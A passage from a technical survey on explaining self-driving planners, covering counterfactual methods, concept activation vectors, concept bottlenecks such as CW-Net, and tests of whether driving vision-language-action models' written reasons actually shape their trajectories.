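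The developers also checked whether high pressure comes before trouble in the simulation. They compared each pressure with the matching risk over the next 2 seconds for collisions and 8 seconds for lane, speed, comfort and the other rules. The average correlation was 0.18 to 0.21 for the head and 0.20 to 0.24 for the exact gradients. It fell to almost zero when they shuffled the pressures in time, so the link is real but weak.

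The head's published average precision of 0.51 for collisions makes its warnings look stronger than they are. The paper compares this figure with a collision rate of 2.4 per cent, but collision events were only 1.6 times as common in the tenth of frames with the highest pressure as in frames overall. The two results are hard to reconcile unless collisions were much more common in the scenarios used to calculate average precision. The factor of 1.6 is therefore a better guide to how useful the warning is.

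None of these tests shows that the head explains the planner. The exact gradient depends on the scene and the trajectory, but not on how the planner produced that trajectory. If two planners brake in the same way for different reasons, even a perfect head would therefore explain both with the same six pressures.

The link with later risk does not change this, because a plan that passes too close to a van is likely to lead to a drive that does the same, whatever caused the planner to select it.

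Training with the same rules connects them somewhat to the planner's behavior, because the rule costs helped set its parameters. But the planner also learned from human drivers, who avoid collisions too, so a particular swerve may not be due to the rules. One test would be to train a second planner without the collision rule. If it swerves around the same cyclist, the planner did not need that rule to learn the swerve. Another would be to move the cyclist closer, keep the noise fixed, and check whether the plan shifts in the direction that reduces the collision cost. The paper leaves such tests to future work.

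### Goals and past actions

Most counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning change only what the agent currently observes. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that this is too narrow, because an agent's goal, its preferences between objectives, unexpected events and social expectations can also determine its behaviour. In their example, a self-driving taxi takes a longer route than its passenger expects because it is on its way to collect a second passenger. No feature of the street explains the detour. If the taxi's goal had been to deliver the first passenger, it would have driven straight to that passenger's destination.

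Past actions can matter in the same way. Two cars may be at the same stop sign with the same traffic around them, but one has just arrived and the other has already waited. Only the second should drive on, yet comparing only their current surroundings would reveal no difference. Gajcin and Dusparic also argue that explanations should cover plans as well as single actions, since few passengers would ask why the steering angle changed slightly.

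Part of this argument applies to any driving planner that receives a route command and its own past motion. An engineer can change the command from "straight" to "right", or change the recorded motion, and run the planner again. Preferences are harder to change. The rule-aligned planner has fixed weights for safety and comfort, so an engineer would have to retrain it to find out what it would do with other weights. A planner trained only on human driving has no explicit weights to change. Gajcin and Dusparic propose a research programme rather than a tested method.

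*Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2023) studies driving agents that receive the last four images of the road. A counterfactual has to change these images consistently. When the researchers applied an existing image generator to a highway simulation, it placed vehicles off the road.

To solve this, they train a smaller network to imitate the agent from a list of vehicle positions and speeds. They search for a small change to this list that alters the smaller network's action, then check whether the original agent also changes its action, since the imitation is not exact. Using a list also avoids half-drawn vehicles, although the search still needs rules to stop two cars from occupying the same place. The method changes the surrounding traffic but not the agent's goal. For a planner that receives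 a route command, adding the command to the list would let the same search cover both the traffic and the goal.

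## Explaining plans through human-readable concepts

The six rule costs of the Rule-Aligned Diffusion Planner have understandable names, but the finished planner does not compute its trajectory from them. Concept-based methods try to connect such names to a network's computation. A concept activation vector locates a concept inside a trained network. A concept bottleneck makes a network compute its output from concept scores, and a wrapper inserts such a bottleneck into a trained network.

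### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors for image classifiers in 2017. A researcher collects examples that show a concept and examples that don't, runs the network on each one, and records the activity $a$ of one hidden layer as a list of numbers. A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups. The concept activation vector $v_C$ has length 1, is perpendicular to this boundary, and points towards the examples that show the concept.

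A clean boundary only shows that the layer contains information about the concept. Whether the output depends on it is a separate matter, which the researcher tests by measuring how fast the explanation target $f$ changes as the activity moves along $v_C$:

$$S_C(o) = \nabla_a f(o)^{\top} v_C .$$

For a classifier, $f$ is a label's score, and the usual summary is the share of images with that label for which $S_C$ is positive. If the score for "zebra" rises along the "striped" direction in 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the share is 0.8. Repeating the procedure with randomly chosen examples in place of striped ones shows how high the share can be by chance.

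A trajectory does not have to be reduced to one number straight away. If $J_a$ is the matrix of derivatives of every waypoint coordinate with respect to the hidden activity, then $J_a v_C$ shows how the concept moves the whole trajectory. In the earlier scene with a lead car and a cyclist, the direction for "slow vehicle ahead" might give (0, 0), (−1, 0), (−3, 0), which slows the car, and the direction for "cyclist on the right" might give (0, 0.5), (0, 1), (0, 0.5), which moves it to the left. But a planner has no labels for grouping scenes for the summary, so the researcher has to define a group, such as all scenes in which the planned speed drops by more than 2 metres per second.

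The examples are harder to collect as well. "Approaching a stopped vehicle" takes a few seconds of video to recognise, and in most recordings of it the ego vehicle is already braking. Suppose one hidden unit responds to the vehicle ahead and another to the ego vehicle's own deceleration. Both are active in the concept's examples, so the linear classifier may learn the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. If the planned speed depends only on the second unit, with a gradient of $(0, -5)$, the sensitivity is

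$$0.6 \times 0 + 0.8 \times (-5) = -4 .$$

This planner ignores the stopped vehicle and just continues to slow down, yet the vehicle appears to cause the braking. Better contrasting examples would show the car braking just as hard for other reasons, such as a red light or a speed hump. The direction would then be close to $(1, 0)$ and the sensitivity close to zero.

Like saliency maps, concept-based explanations need a score margin as their target when the planner picks from fixed candidates, and fixed noise when it is a diffusion planner.

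### Steering a forecast along a direction

A more direct test is to change the hidden activity and watch the trajectory. Taş and Wagner did this in *Words in Motion* (2024), with transformer networks that forecast how road users will move. They first showed that simple linear classifiers could read properties such as speed and direction from the hidden activity. Then they computed a direction between opposing properties, for instance from slow to fast, and added a multiple of it while the network was running:

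$$a' = a + \alpha v .$$

The forecasts changed and remained physically feasible. This is stronger evidence than a linear classifier alone could give, because the edit affected the network's output. However, the properties described the motion of the road user under study, so they were close to the output. Making a forecast faster by adding "fast" shows where the network encodes speed, but not what in the scene led to the high-speed forecast, which is what an engineer usually wants to know about a planner.

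Taş and Wagner refined their directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites hidden activity as a combination of a few features from a large stock. It computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat{a} = W_d z + b_d,$$

and its training minimises $\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$. The first term makes the reconstruction $\hat{a}$ accurate and the second keeps most features at zero. With the refined directions, the forecasts changed more evenly as $\alpha$ increased.

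Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder without choosing the concepts first, so it could help them find causes that nobody thought of. They then have to name each feature by looking at the scenes that activate it most, and the name can be wrong. For example, a feature named "stopped bus" may respond to any large flat surface.

Switching the feature off and rerunning the planner measures the feature's influence on the plan. As with generated images, the fair baseline is the plan for the reconstruction, not the original plan.

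In the robotics paper *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) found groups of internal units associated with words such as "slow" and "up", and changed a robot's movements by activating them. This result is compatible with the logit lens's failure to find removed objects in Alpamayo 1, since a network may store motion in a form related to words but store objects in another form.

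### Why a bottleneck suits some planners better than others

Koh and colleagues proposed concept bottleneck models in 2020, mainly for classifiers. One part of the network, $g$, converts the input into $K$ concept scores, and another part, $r$, computes the output from those scores alone:

$$c = g(o), \qquad y = r(c).$$

A user can correct a wrong score by hand and see how the output changes.

A handful of concepts may be enough to determine an image's label, but a trajectory requires much more information. Ten yes-or-no concepts have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, so a regression planner with such a bottleneck could produce at most 1,024 different trajectories. If the concepts were ones like "stopped vehicle ahead" and "bend ahead", it would plan the same trajectory whether the vehicle was 10 or 40 metres away, and whether the bend was gentle or sharp.

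Developers can let the concept scores vary continuously, but the scores can then carry information unrelated to the concepts they are named after. Developers can instead send the lane geometry and distances directly to the last stage, which lets part of the decision bypass the concepts.

A scoring planner largely avoids this problem because its candidate trajectories already contain the geometry, so the concepts only have to help rank those trajectories. In the example below, the final stage multiplies the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" by −4 and the score for "stopping on a clear road" by −2, and adds the results.

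| Candidate | Approaching stopped vehicle | Stopping on a clear road | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.8 | 0 | −3.2 |
| Brake | 0.1 | 0.9 | −2.2 |

Braking wins by 1.0 because the first concept favours it by 2.8 and the second counts against it by 1.8. These contributions are much like the cost terms that a classical planner can compare. If an engineer sets the first concept to zero for both candidates, the totals become 0 and −1.8, and the car keeps its speed. This test takes almost no computing and needs no edited image, but it requires concept scores that differ between candidates. One set of scores for the whole scene would give every candidate the same total.

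### Concept Gridlock and its 643 phrases

An early bottleneck for driving signals avoided the need for labelled training data. Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Driving through the Concept Gridlock*, collected 643 phrases such as "a car in the lane ahead in close proximity". Some came from the language model GPT-3.5 and the rest from scene descriptions in nuScenes. To score an image against the phrases, they used CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give an image and a matching caption similar vectors. Each concept score is the cosine similarity

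$$c_k = \frac{g_{\text{image}}(x) \cdot g_{\text{text}}(s_k)}{\lVert g_{\text{image}}(x) \rVert \, \lVert g_{\text{text}}(s_k) \rVert},$$

where $x$ is the image and $s_k$ the phrase. A transformer designed for long sequences, called Longformer, then receives the scores for a series of frames and predicts either the steering angle or the distance to the vehicle ahead. Both outputs are single numbers, which makes the task much easier than planning a trajectory.

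The researchers compared the concepts with ordinary image features on highway recordings from Comma.ai and on 250 nuScenes scenes. The table gives mean absolute errors, with distances in metres. All the models use Longformer except the last, which comes from earlier work on adaptive cruise control.

| Image features | Comma.ai distance | Comma.ai steering | nuScenes distance | nuScenes steering |
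|---|---|---|---|---|
| 643 concepts | 0.97 | 0.70 | 4.21 | 1.89 |
| CLIP | 7.95 | 0.03 | 5.46 | 0.57 |
| Vision transformer | 5.23 | 0.06 | 1.31 | 3.75 |
| ResNet | 3.79 | 0.03 | 26.5 | 5.87 |
| ResNet with GapFormer | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

Echterhoff and colleagues call the concept model competitive. This is a fair description of its distance predictions on the highway recordings, where only GapFormer does better. But the concept model's steering error on the same recordings is roughly 9 to 23 times that of the other models.

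The predictions also depend on more than the concepts, because Longformer receives the recent history of the car's speed, steering angle and distance to the vehicle ahead. The highway data has four frames per second, so if the vehicle ahead is pulling away at 1 metre per second, repeating the last measured distance would be wrong by only 0.25 metres. The comparison includes no model without image features, so it doesn't show how accurate predictions from the history alone would be.

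Nor is the layer of 643 concepts much of a bottleneck. CLIP describes an image with 512 numbers, and each concept score is a fixed weighted sum of those numbers once they have been scaled to length 1. If $e$ is the scaled image vector and the rows of $T$ are the scaled phrase vectors, the scores are $c = Te$. With more phrases than dimensions, and phrases varied enough to cover every dimension, the calculation can be reversed:

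$$e = (T^{\top}T)^{-1}T^{\top}c .$$

Longformer could then recover everything in the image vector, whether or not any phrase describes it. This also means the concepts cannot add information to CLIP's own features, so the drop in highway distance error from 7.95 to 0.97 metres must come from presenting that information in a form that is easier to learn from.

Fewer concepts often worked better. On the highway recordings, the distance error was 3.48 metres with 24 randomly chosen phrases, 0.22 with 100 and 0.97 with all 643. On nuScenes, it was 1.85 metres with 24 phrases, 0.02 with 48 and 4.21 with all of them. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that near-duplicate phrases worsen the results with the full set. But 48 random phrases seem unlikely to reduce the error to 2 centimetres, and only about 25 of the 250 scenes were used for testing, so chance may explain much of the pattern.

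Crowdworkers watched 50 short clips from each dataset and judged whether the three concepts predicted for each clip described the scene. A majority found at least one concept correct in 94 per cent of nuScenes clips and 90 per cent of highway clips. Requiring only one correct concept is lenient, and the individual ratings imply that on average 58 per cent of the concepts were correct for nuScenes and 52 per cent for the highway data.

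These ratings also don't measure how much each concept influences the prediction. The explanations list the highest-scoring concepts, but a concept can score highly without affecting the prediction, just as a bush can receive a high attention weight without affecting the steering. Multiplying each score by its gradient would give a rough estimate of its contribution.

### From game-playing agents to a test car

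Many developers already have a planner that drives well and would prefer not to train a new one around a bottleneck. Kenny, Tucker and Shah proposed a wrapper for reinforcement-learning agents in 2023, in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*. They kept the part of the agent that encodes the situation and replaced the part that chooses an action. A person picks typical situations, called prototypes, for each action, and the wrapper computes the action from the current situation's similarity to them:

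$$\hat{u}_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\mathrm{sim}\bigl(\phi_j(e(s)),\, p_j\bigr).$$

Here $e(s)$ is the agent's own encoding of situation $s$, $\phi_j$ is a small trained transformation, $p_j$ is a prototype and $w_{kj}$ links it to action $k$. The wrapper learns to copy the original agent's actions. In a racing game, the explanation for steering left is that the current situation resembles a particular example of a left turn.

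CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network) applies the idea to a real car, with named concepts in place of prototypes. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, first described it in a preprint, and Nature published the paper on 2 September 2026. The team came from MIT and Motional, a company that develops robotaxis. Motional's planner generates candidate trajectories and scores them. CW-Net sits in the middle of the scoring network, converts its internal activity into concept scores such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and passes these to the final stage that ranks the candidates. In general form,

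$$\hat{s}_i = r\bigl(c(a_i)\bigr), \qquad \tau^{*} = \tau_{\arg\max_i \hat{s}_i},$$

where $a_i$ is the network's activity for candidate $\tau_i$.

Such a wrapper is trained so that its concept scores match the labels and its choice of trajectory matches the original planner's. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the training data consisted of 130 million scenes, each labelled with several concepts. Few other groups could assemble a dataset of that size.

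Momchil Tomov of Motional, one of the paper's two senior authors, says the difference in driving performance is less than 1 per cent. The preprint reports differences of 1.1 and 1.3 per cent on two measures, but both favour CW-Net, so the wrapper did not make the car drive measurably worse. Planners with similar averages can still make different decisions. If two planners each fail in 20 of 1,000 scenes and share only 10 of those failures, their failure rates are the same but their results differ in 20 scenes.

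### Three unexpected stops

The team road-tested an experimental planner that had known gaps, with a safety driver in the car. Three cases from these tests show what the explanations added.

In the first case, the car kept stopping near a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. Centrum.cz's *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu*, a Czech news report, describes a high score on the display for "close to another vehicle". The driver tested this explanation by changing the car's position relative to the parked vehicles. The score fell, and the car drove on.

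This case is nevertheless weak evidence for the bottleneck. Kenny and colleagues state in a footnote that it used a variant of CW-Net that ran in parallel with the planner, so the concept scores had no effect on the decision. This variant is closer to a linear classifier on hidden activity. Changing the car's position also altered the planner's whole view of the scene, which could have affected both the score and the plan without one causing the other.

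The second case involved a traffic cone. The car repeatedly stopped near it, and the driver blamed the cone. But the display showed a high score for "approaching stopped vehicle", although no stopped vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, concludes that the planner was hallucinating a vehicle because of patterns in its training data.

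Removing the cone shows that the cone was not necessary for the stop, but not that the planner represented a vehicle. Cars in the training data often slow down behind stopped vehicles, so a network could learn to raise this score whenever a candidate trajectory slows down for any reason. The label would then mean something closer to "about to stop". Setting the score to zero and ranking the candidates again would show whether the stop depended on it. To find out what the score represents, the researchers could compare it across other stops, such as those at red lights with no vehicle ahead.

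In the third case, the car stopped for a cyclist every time, and the safety driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the score for "close to cyclist" stayed low, so the driver became more cautious. Later analysis showed that the planner had chosen trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and that a separate emergency braking system had stopped the car.

According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not set up to receive data about cyclists. No amount of labelled data could have taught the concept layer to detect cyclists, except through indirect clues, because its input did not include them. The low score was therefore correct about the planner, and it would probably have been low for any cyclist. An engineer could have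 found the same fault by reading the list of the planner's inputs. The safety driver could not see that list, but the display gave a reason for caution before any accident happened.

The low score was informative only because the driver could see the cyclist. A low score alone can mean either that no cyclist is present or that the planner failed to register one. A display that also shows the perception system's detections would let someone who looks only at the logs see that the score was low even though a cyclist had been detected.

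### What the online studies measured

The 2024 preprint reports an online study of 120 participants. People who saw CW-Net's explanations agreed less with a mistaken belief about the car's behaviour than those who did not, with average ratings of 3.37 and 5.46. This matters in practice because a safety driver who blames the cone will expect the car to drive on once the cone has gone.

The Nature version describes its studies differently, so these results should not be treated as final. The Rundown reports one study with nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another that analysed 99 people after removing those who failed attention checks. In the second study, participants predicted the vehicle's behaviour better with concept explanations than with information about speed and steering, including during surprising events.

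The second study used recordings from public roads in Las Vegas, made while a person drove the car. A participant who sees a label such as "approaching stopped vehicle" can guess that the car will slow down, even if no planner had used the label. Speed and steering information contains no comparable description of the scene, so the comparison cannot separate the value of describing the traffic from the value of explaining the planner. A further test could show a third group labels from an ordinary object detector. If CW-Net's labels led to better predictions than those, the gain would have to come from what they reveal about the planner.

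According to The Rundown's summary of the researchers' project page, CW-Net is a proof of concept tested with one type of planner and a limited number of scenarios. Drivers also needed time to learn how to interpret the probabilities. None of the studies measured whether the explanations prevent crashes.

### Names and contents of concept scores

MIT News quotes lead author Eoin Kenny as calling CW-Net "causally faithful in how it makes decisions". The main design supports this claim because the final ranking of candidates passes through the concept scores, so changing a score can change the plan. Few other methods in this field have this property. A saliency map plays no part in the decision it explains, and neither does the attribution head of the Rule-Aligned Diffusion Planner.

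Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that learned concept scores can encode information beyond the concepts they are meant to represent, a problem known as concept leakage. Suppose the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" is 0.91 when the road bends left and 0.94 when it bends right. A person would read both as "very likely". But if the final stage multiplies the score by 50, the difference becomes 1.5 points, which is more than the 1.0-point margin between braking and keeping speed in the earlier example. The decision would then depend on the direction of the bend, while the display would show a stopped vehicle as the reason.

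Training a wrapper to imitate a planner can lead its concept scores to carry information beyond the named concepts. The original planner may use many details that have no named concept, such as lane width. If the concept layer is also trained to imitate the planner, encoding those details in small differences between scores makes the imitation more accurate. Even a concept layer trained only on labels produces scores that vary with distance, lighting and its own uncertainty, and the final stage can learn to use that variation. Driving performance almost identical to the original's could therefore mean either that the concepts cover nearly everything the original planner used, or that their scores also carry the unnamed details.

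In the preprint, CW-Net detects concepts with a precision of 23 per cent and a recall of 77 per cent, so a concept was present in fewer than a quarter of the cases in which the network reported it. This low precision is less serious for rare concepts. If a concept is present in 20 of 1,000 moments, these figures imply about 15 correct detections and 52 false alarms. The network would still correctly report the concept as absent in about 95 per cent of the moments without it.

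A planner that acted on every false alarm should often brake for vehicles that don't exist, yet the wrapped planner drove about as well as the original. Its final stage may have learned to ignore weak or implausible scores, which would be harmless. It may also respond to small differences in a concept's score that reflect something other than the named concept.

One way to distinguish these possibilities is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the final stage. In the candidate example, the totals become −4 for keeping speed and −2 for braking, so braking still scores higher. If rounding changes many of the real planner's choices, those choices depended on more than whether each concept was present. Some of the lost information may be legitimate, such as how near the stopped vehicle is, so a researcher could also test for information that clearly doesn't belong by training a small model to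 predict the curve of the road from the concept scores alone. Swapping the scores between two scenes with the same concept labels and the same candidates would show whether such information affects the plan.

The concept scores explain the planner in use only if the wrapped planner controls the car. If a company keeps the original planner in control and runs CW-Net beside it, as in the parked-cars case, the scores describe a copy trained to agree with the original, and they are least reliable in scenes where the two disagree.

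### Braking that the scorer did not choose

Tomov writes of CW-Net, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it." But in his own account of the cyclist, the car braked although no concept triggered it, and the planner would have driven on. The claim would be accurate if it were limited to the choice among candidate trajectories.

That choice is only one stage between the sensors and the brakes. At an earlier stage, a generator decides which trajectories the scorer will compare. Kenny and colleagues excluded a fourth road case from their account because the generator had caused the braking. If every candidate brakes, the concept scores can explain why the planner preferred gentle braking to hard braking, but not why it didn't continue at the same speed. An engineer could detect this by checking whether any candidate maintains the car's speed.

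Safety rules may replace the planner's chosen trajectory, as they did for the cyclist. The explanation then concerns a plan that the car never carried out, and an observer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the car stopped because of the highest-scoring concept. Every other method that explains a planner has the same limit. A saliency map for the cyclist scene would have shown what influenced a trajectory that would have led to a collision, but not why the car stopped.

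This is easier to fix than the rest of the problem. The car's software detects when the emergency system intervenes, so the display can show the intervention and put the rejected trajectory next to the one the car followed. The safety driver would then have learned at the first stop that the planner had not chosen to stop, and the low cyclist score could have helped explain why.

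## Written reasons produced alongside the trajectory

A concept bottleneck can only use names that its developers chose in advance. A VLA model writes its own sentence, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side", and then produces a trajectory. The sentence is easier to read than a saliency map and can mention things the developers didn't list. But CW-Net's final ranking depends on its concept scores, whereas a VLA model can usually plan from the images without using its sentence.

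### From bird species to driving

In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) trained a network to write sentences justifying the labels of bird photographs. It might explain that a bird is a western grebe because it has a long white neck, a pointed yellow beak and a red eye. An ordinary caption about a large bird with a white neck would also fit a Laysan albatross. To make the sentences more specific, the researchers set the reward to $p(C \mid w)$, the probability that a second network assigned to the correct species $C$ given only the sentence $w$.

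The network wrote each sentence after the classifier had chosen the label, so the sentence could not affect the label. Hendricks and colleagues therefore call their sentences justifications. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) added a check that each phrase, such as "red eye", matches something in the image.

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, brought the idea to driving. One network predicted acceleration and changes of course from dashcam video, and a second wrote sentences such as "The car slows down because it is about to merge with the busy highway". To connect the two, the researchers either gave them the same attention map or penalised differences between their maps:

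$$L_a = \lambda \sum_{t,i} \alpha^{c}_{t,i}\,\bigl(\log \alpha^{c}_{t,i} - \log \alpha^{j}_{t,i}\bigr),$$

where $\alpha^{c}_{t,i}$ is the driving network's attention to image region $i$ at time $t$, and $\alpha^{j}_{t,i}$ is the writing network's. Shared attention makes both networks look at the same places, but they may still use what is there differently.

The training sentences came from BDD-X, a dataset of 6,984 videos and over 26,000 driving actions. Annotators watched each video, imagined they were driving instructors, and wrote what the driver did and why. They could not know the driver's actual reasons, let alone a network's. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this. They report that aligning the attention generally brought the generated sentences closer to the annotators' versions, which is evidence that the sentences are plausible but not that they are faithful to how the network made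 its decisions.

### How the text can reach the trajectory

In VLA models the sentence comes first, so it can affect the plan. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, studied four models that cover three possible routes:

- AutoVLA writes its reason and then a series of action tokens, each standing for a short movement. The reason is part of the context from which the model predicts every token.
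- Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 write one sentence and pass the language model's internal activity to a diffusion module, which produces the trajectory.
- ORION answers several questions about the scene, then summarises its internal state in a single planning embedding, a list of numbers from which another network generates the trajectory.

In some models, the planning module does not receive the written reasoning, which is why Manalu and colleagues excluded OmniDrive. In the four models they kept, the planning module does receive it, but the camera images can also influence the trajectory without passing through the written reasoning. Knowing that the reasoning can influence the trajectory therefore does not show how much it does.

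Written reasons need two separate tests, because a model can pass either one and fail the other. The first changes the reason and keeps the images fixed, to check whether the trajectory depends on the reason's content. The second changes the images and lets the model write a new reason, to check whether the reason changes to match the scene.

### Changing the reason and keeping the images

Manalu and colleagues edited each model's own reason in five ways. They deleted it, replaced it with meaningless characters of the same length, or swapped its decision for one from another scene. They also had a language model change the decision's meaning, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", or negated the decision with a fixed template.

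Any change of wording can move a trajectory slightly, so they compared each edit with a paraphrase that kept the meaning. If $\tau$ is the trajectory for the original reason, $\tau_T$ the one after edit $T$ and $\tau_P$ the one after the paraphrase, the effect in one scene is

$$\Delta_T = \mathrm{ADE}(\tau_T, \tau) - \mathrm{ADE}(\tau_P, \tau).$$

The researchers ran the models with three random seeds on 799 nuScenes scenes from DriveLM, a dataset with written questions and answers, and on 349 recorded events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset. The table gives the average effects in metres. The last column shows how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras.

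| Model and dataset | Deleted | Filler | Swapped | Rewritten | Negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
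| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

Removing the text changed the outputs of AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. An empty or meaningless reason may be as far outside these models' training data as a grey patch in an image, so this effect is not evidence that they use the content. Rewriting the decisions strongly changed Alpamayo-R1's output, but swapping or negating them hardly did, which suggests that the wording of the rewrites mattered as well as their meaning.

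Alpamayo-1.5's plan changed in response to all three changes of meaning. Deleting the reason had no more effect than paraphrasing it, and the plan stayed nearly the same. A false reason can therefore change the plan, even though the model doesn't need a reason to produce the original one. The images and the written reason seem to be redundant, with either one enough to produce the plan.

Subtracting the paraphrase distance can understate an effect. If a change in wording moves a trajectory by $n$ metres and a change in meaning moves it by $e$ metres in an unrelated direction, the combined distance is about $\sqrt{n^2+e^2}$. With $n = 1$ and $e = 0.5$, subtracting the paraphrase distance leaves $\sqrt{1.25} - 1 = 0.12$ metres, less than a quarter of the real effect. The small figures for ORION and AutoVLA may be too low for this reason if those models are sensitive to wording. A signed quantity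 such as forward distance avoids the problem because random changes in both directions average out.

### Shuffled words and imaginary pedestrians

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured forward distance in the CARLA driving simulator. The study first reinserted each model's unedited reason, which did not change this distance at all, so the insertion procedure itself had no effect.

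For ORION, they took a reason that the model had written before braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. The planned position after 3 seconds moved back by 0.437 metres on average, compared with 0.429 metres for the same words in random order and 0.846 metres for the word "depicts" repeated many times. The text affected ORION's plan, but not through its meaning. This agrees with the small content effects that Manalu and colleagues measured.

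With Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, the planned position after 2 seconds was 0.35 metres further back when the reason mentioned a nonexistent pedestrian, 0.39 metres further back when it mentioned a nonexistent car, and 0.08 metres further forward when it was a reason to accelerate. When the researchers inserted the reason mentioning the car at every step of a closed-loop drive, the vehicle was 20.1 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. On another empty road, the model had stopped for nonexistent obstacles and failed to finish in all four trials, but it finished every time when the reason to accelerate was inserted.

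The Alpamayo models were trained on real recordings, so simulated images may weaken the influence of their cameras. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the effect sizes as upper limits. The direction of the effects is still strong evidence that Alpamayo-1.5 uses the meaning of its reasons.

### Is camera blanking a fair yardstick?

Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasons and trajectories weak, mainly because the largest content effect for Alpamayo-1.5 was only 19.46 per cent of the effect of blanking its cameras. Like the scores in deletion tests of saliency maps, this percentage depends on how far blank images move the plan. If blanking moved it by 1 metre, the same 0.64-metre content effect would be 64 per cent.

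The two changes also differ greatly in size. Blank cameras remove the road, the traffic and the signals, while the edited sentence changes one decision. By another comparison, 0.64 metres isn't small, since it is close to the average shift that Panda and colleagues measured after removing a bus. The comparison is rough because they used a different dataset and mostly blank cameras.

Comparing each shift with the shift the new reason implies would be more informative. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and plans 6.4 seconds ahead. It covers 64 metres if it keeps its speed, but stops after about 17 metres if it brakes at 3 metres per second squared. A plan that fully followed a change from "keep speed" to "stop" would therefore end about 47 metres further back. A change from "nudge left" to "nudge right" might require a shift of only 1 metre. The rewritten reasons moved Alpamayo-1.5's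 final waypoint by 2.09 metres on average, which would be a small part of the first shift but more than the second.

A planner should not always follow its written reason. If it mistakenly writes that the road is clear while a pedestrian is in view, the images should override the text. Inserting a false reason may therefore have little effect on a safe planner's trajectory.

### Removing the object that the reason names

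For the test on images, Manalu and colleagues identified the object named in each model's reason and removed it from every camera view and frame where it appeared. They compared three removal tools and chose ObjectClear, which also removes shadows and reflections. Five people rated it 4.61 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.65 and 3.40 for the other two. The final set contained 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

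None of the new reasons mentioned the removed object as still present or relevant, which shows that the text depends on the images. But a captioning program with no connection to the planner would also stop mentioning a truck that had been removed. Showing that the truck mattered to the plan would require the trajectory to change more when the truck is removed than when a similar object that the reason did not mention is removed.

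The trajectory did not always change to match a new written reason. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. Without the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the trajectory stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues give examples of such mismatches but do not report how often they occur.

Naming causes is harder than naming visible objects. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao et al., 2026) tested 13 models on objects that affected the car, objects that could soon affect it, and visible but irrelevant objects. The ten driving models were on average 6.8 percentage points more accurate on objects that affected the car than on irrelevant ones, so they tended to treat irrelevant objects as causes. The three general vision-language models showed the opposite tendency.

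Across the 13 models, accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to trajectory error (correlation −0.1). This comparison between models cannot show whether any one model uses its own reasons. Answers in the wrong format counted as errors, so low scores may understate a model's accuracy. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9 per cent, below the 45.8 per cent expected from guessing, which may be partly due to its answer format.

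### Left and right

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited reasons matched the trajectories that followed them. They took the scenes in which a model's written reason included a planned move to the left or right and recorded the side on which the trajectory ended.

| Model and dataset | Ended on the stated side | Share | Median gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
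| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 92.6% | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89.2% | Not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 48.8% | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 45.8% | 0.01 m |

The Alpamayo results are what coin tosses would produce. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the stated direction gives almost no information about the trajectory. But the endpoint is a poor measure of a small movement within a lane. A car that follows a bend of radius $R$ for a distance $s$ ends up about

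$$\frac{s^2}{2R}$$

to the side. Over 64 metres on a gentle bend with a radius of 500 metres, that is 4.1 metres. If the car nudges half a metre left on a bend to the right, it still ends 3.6 metres to the right, and the test counts the reason as wrong. The test can also miss a car that moves around a truck and returns to the centre of its lane.

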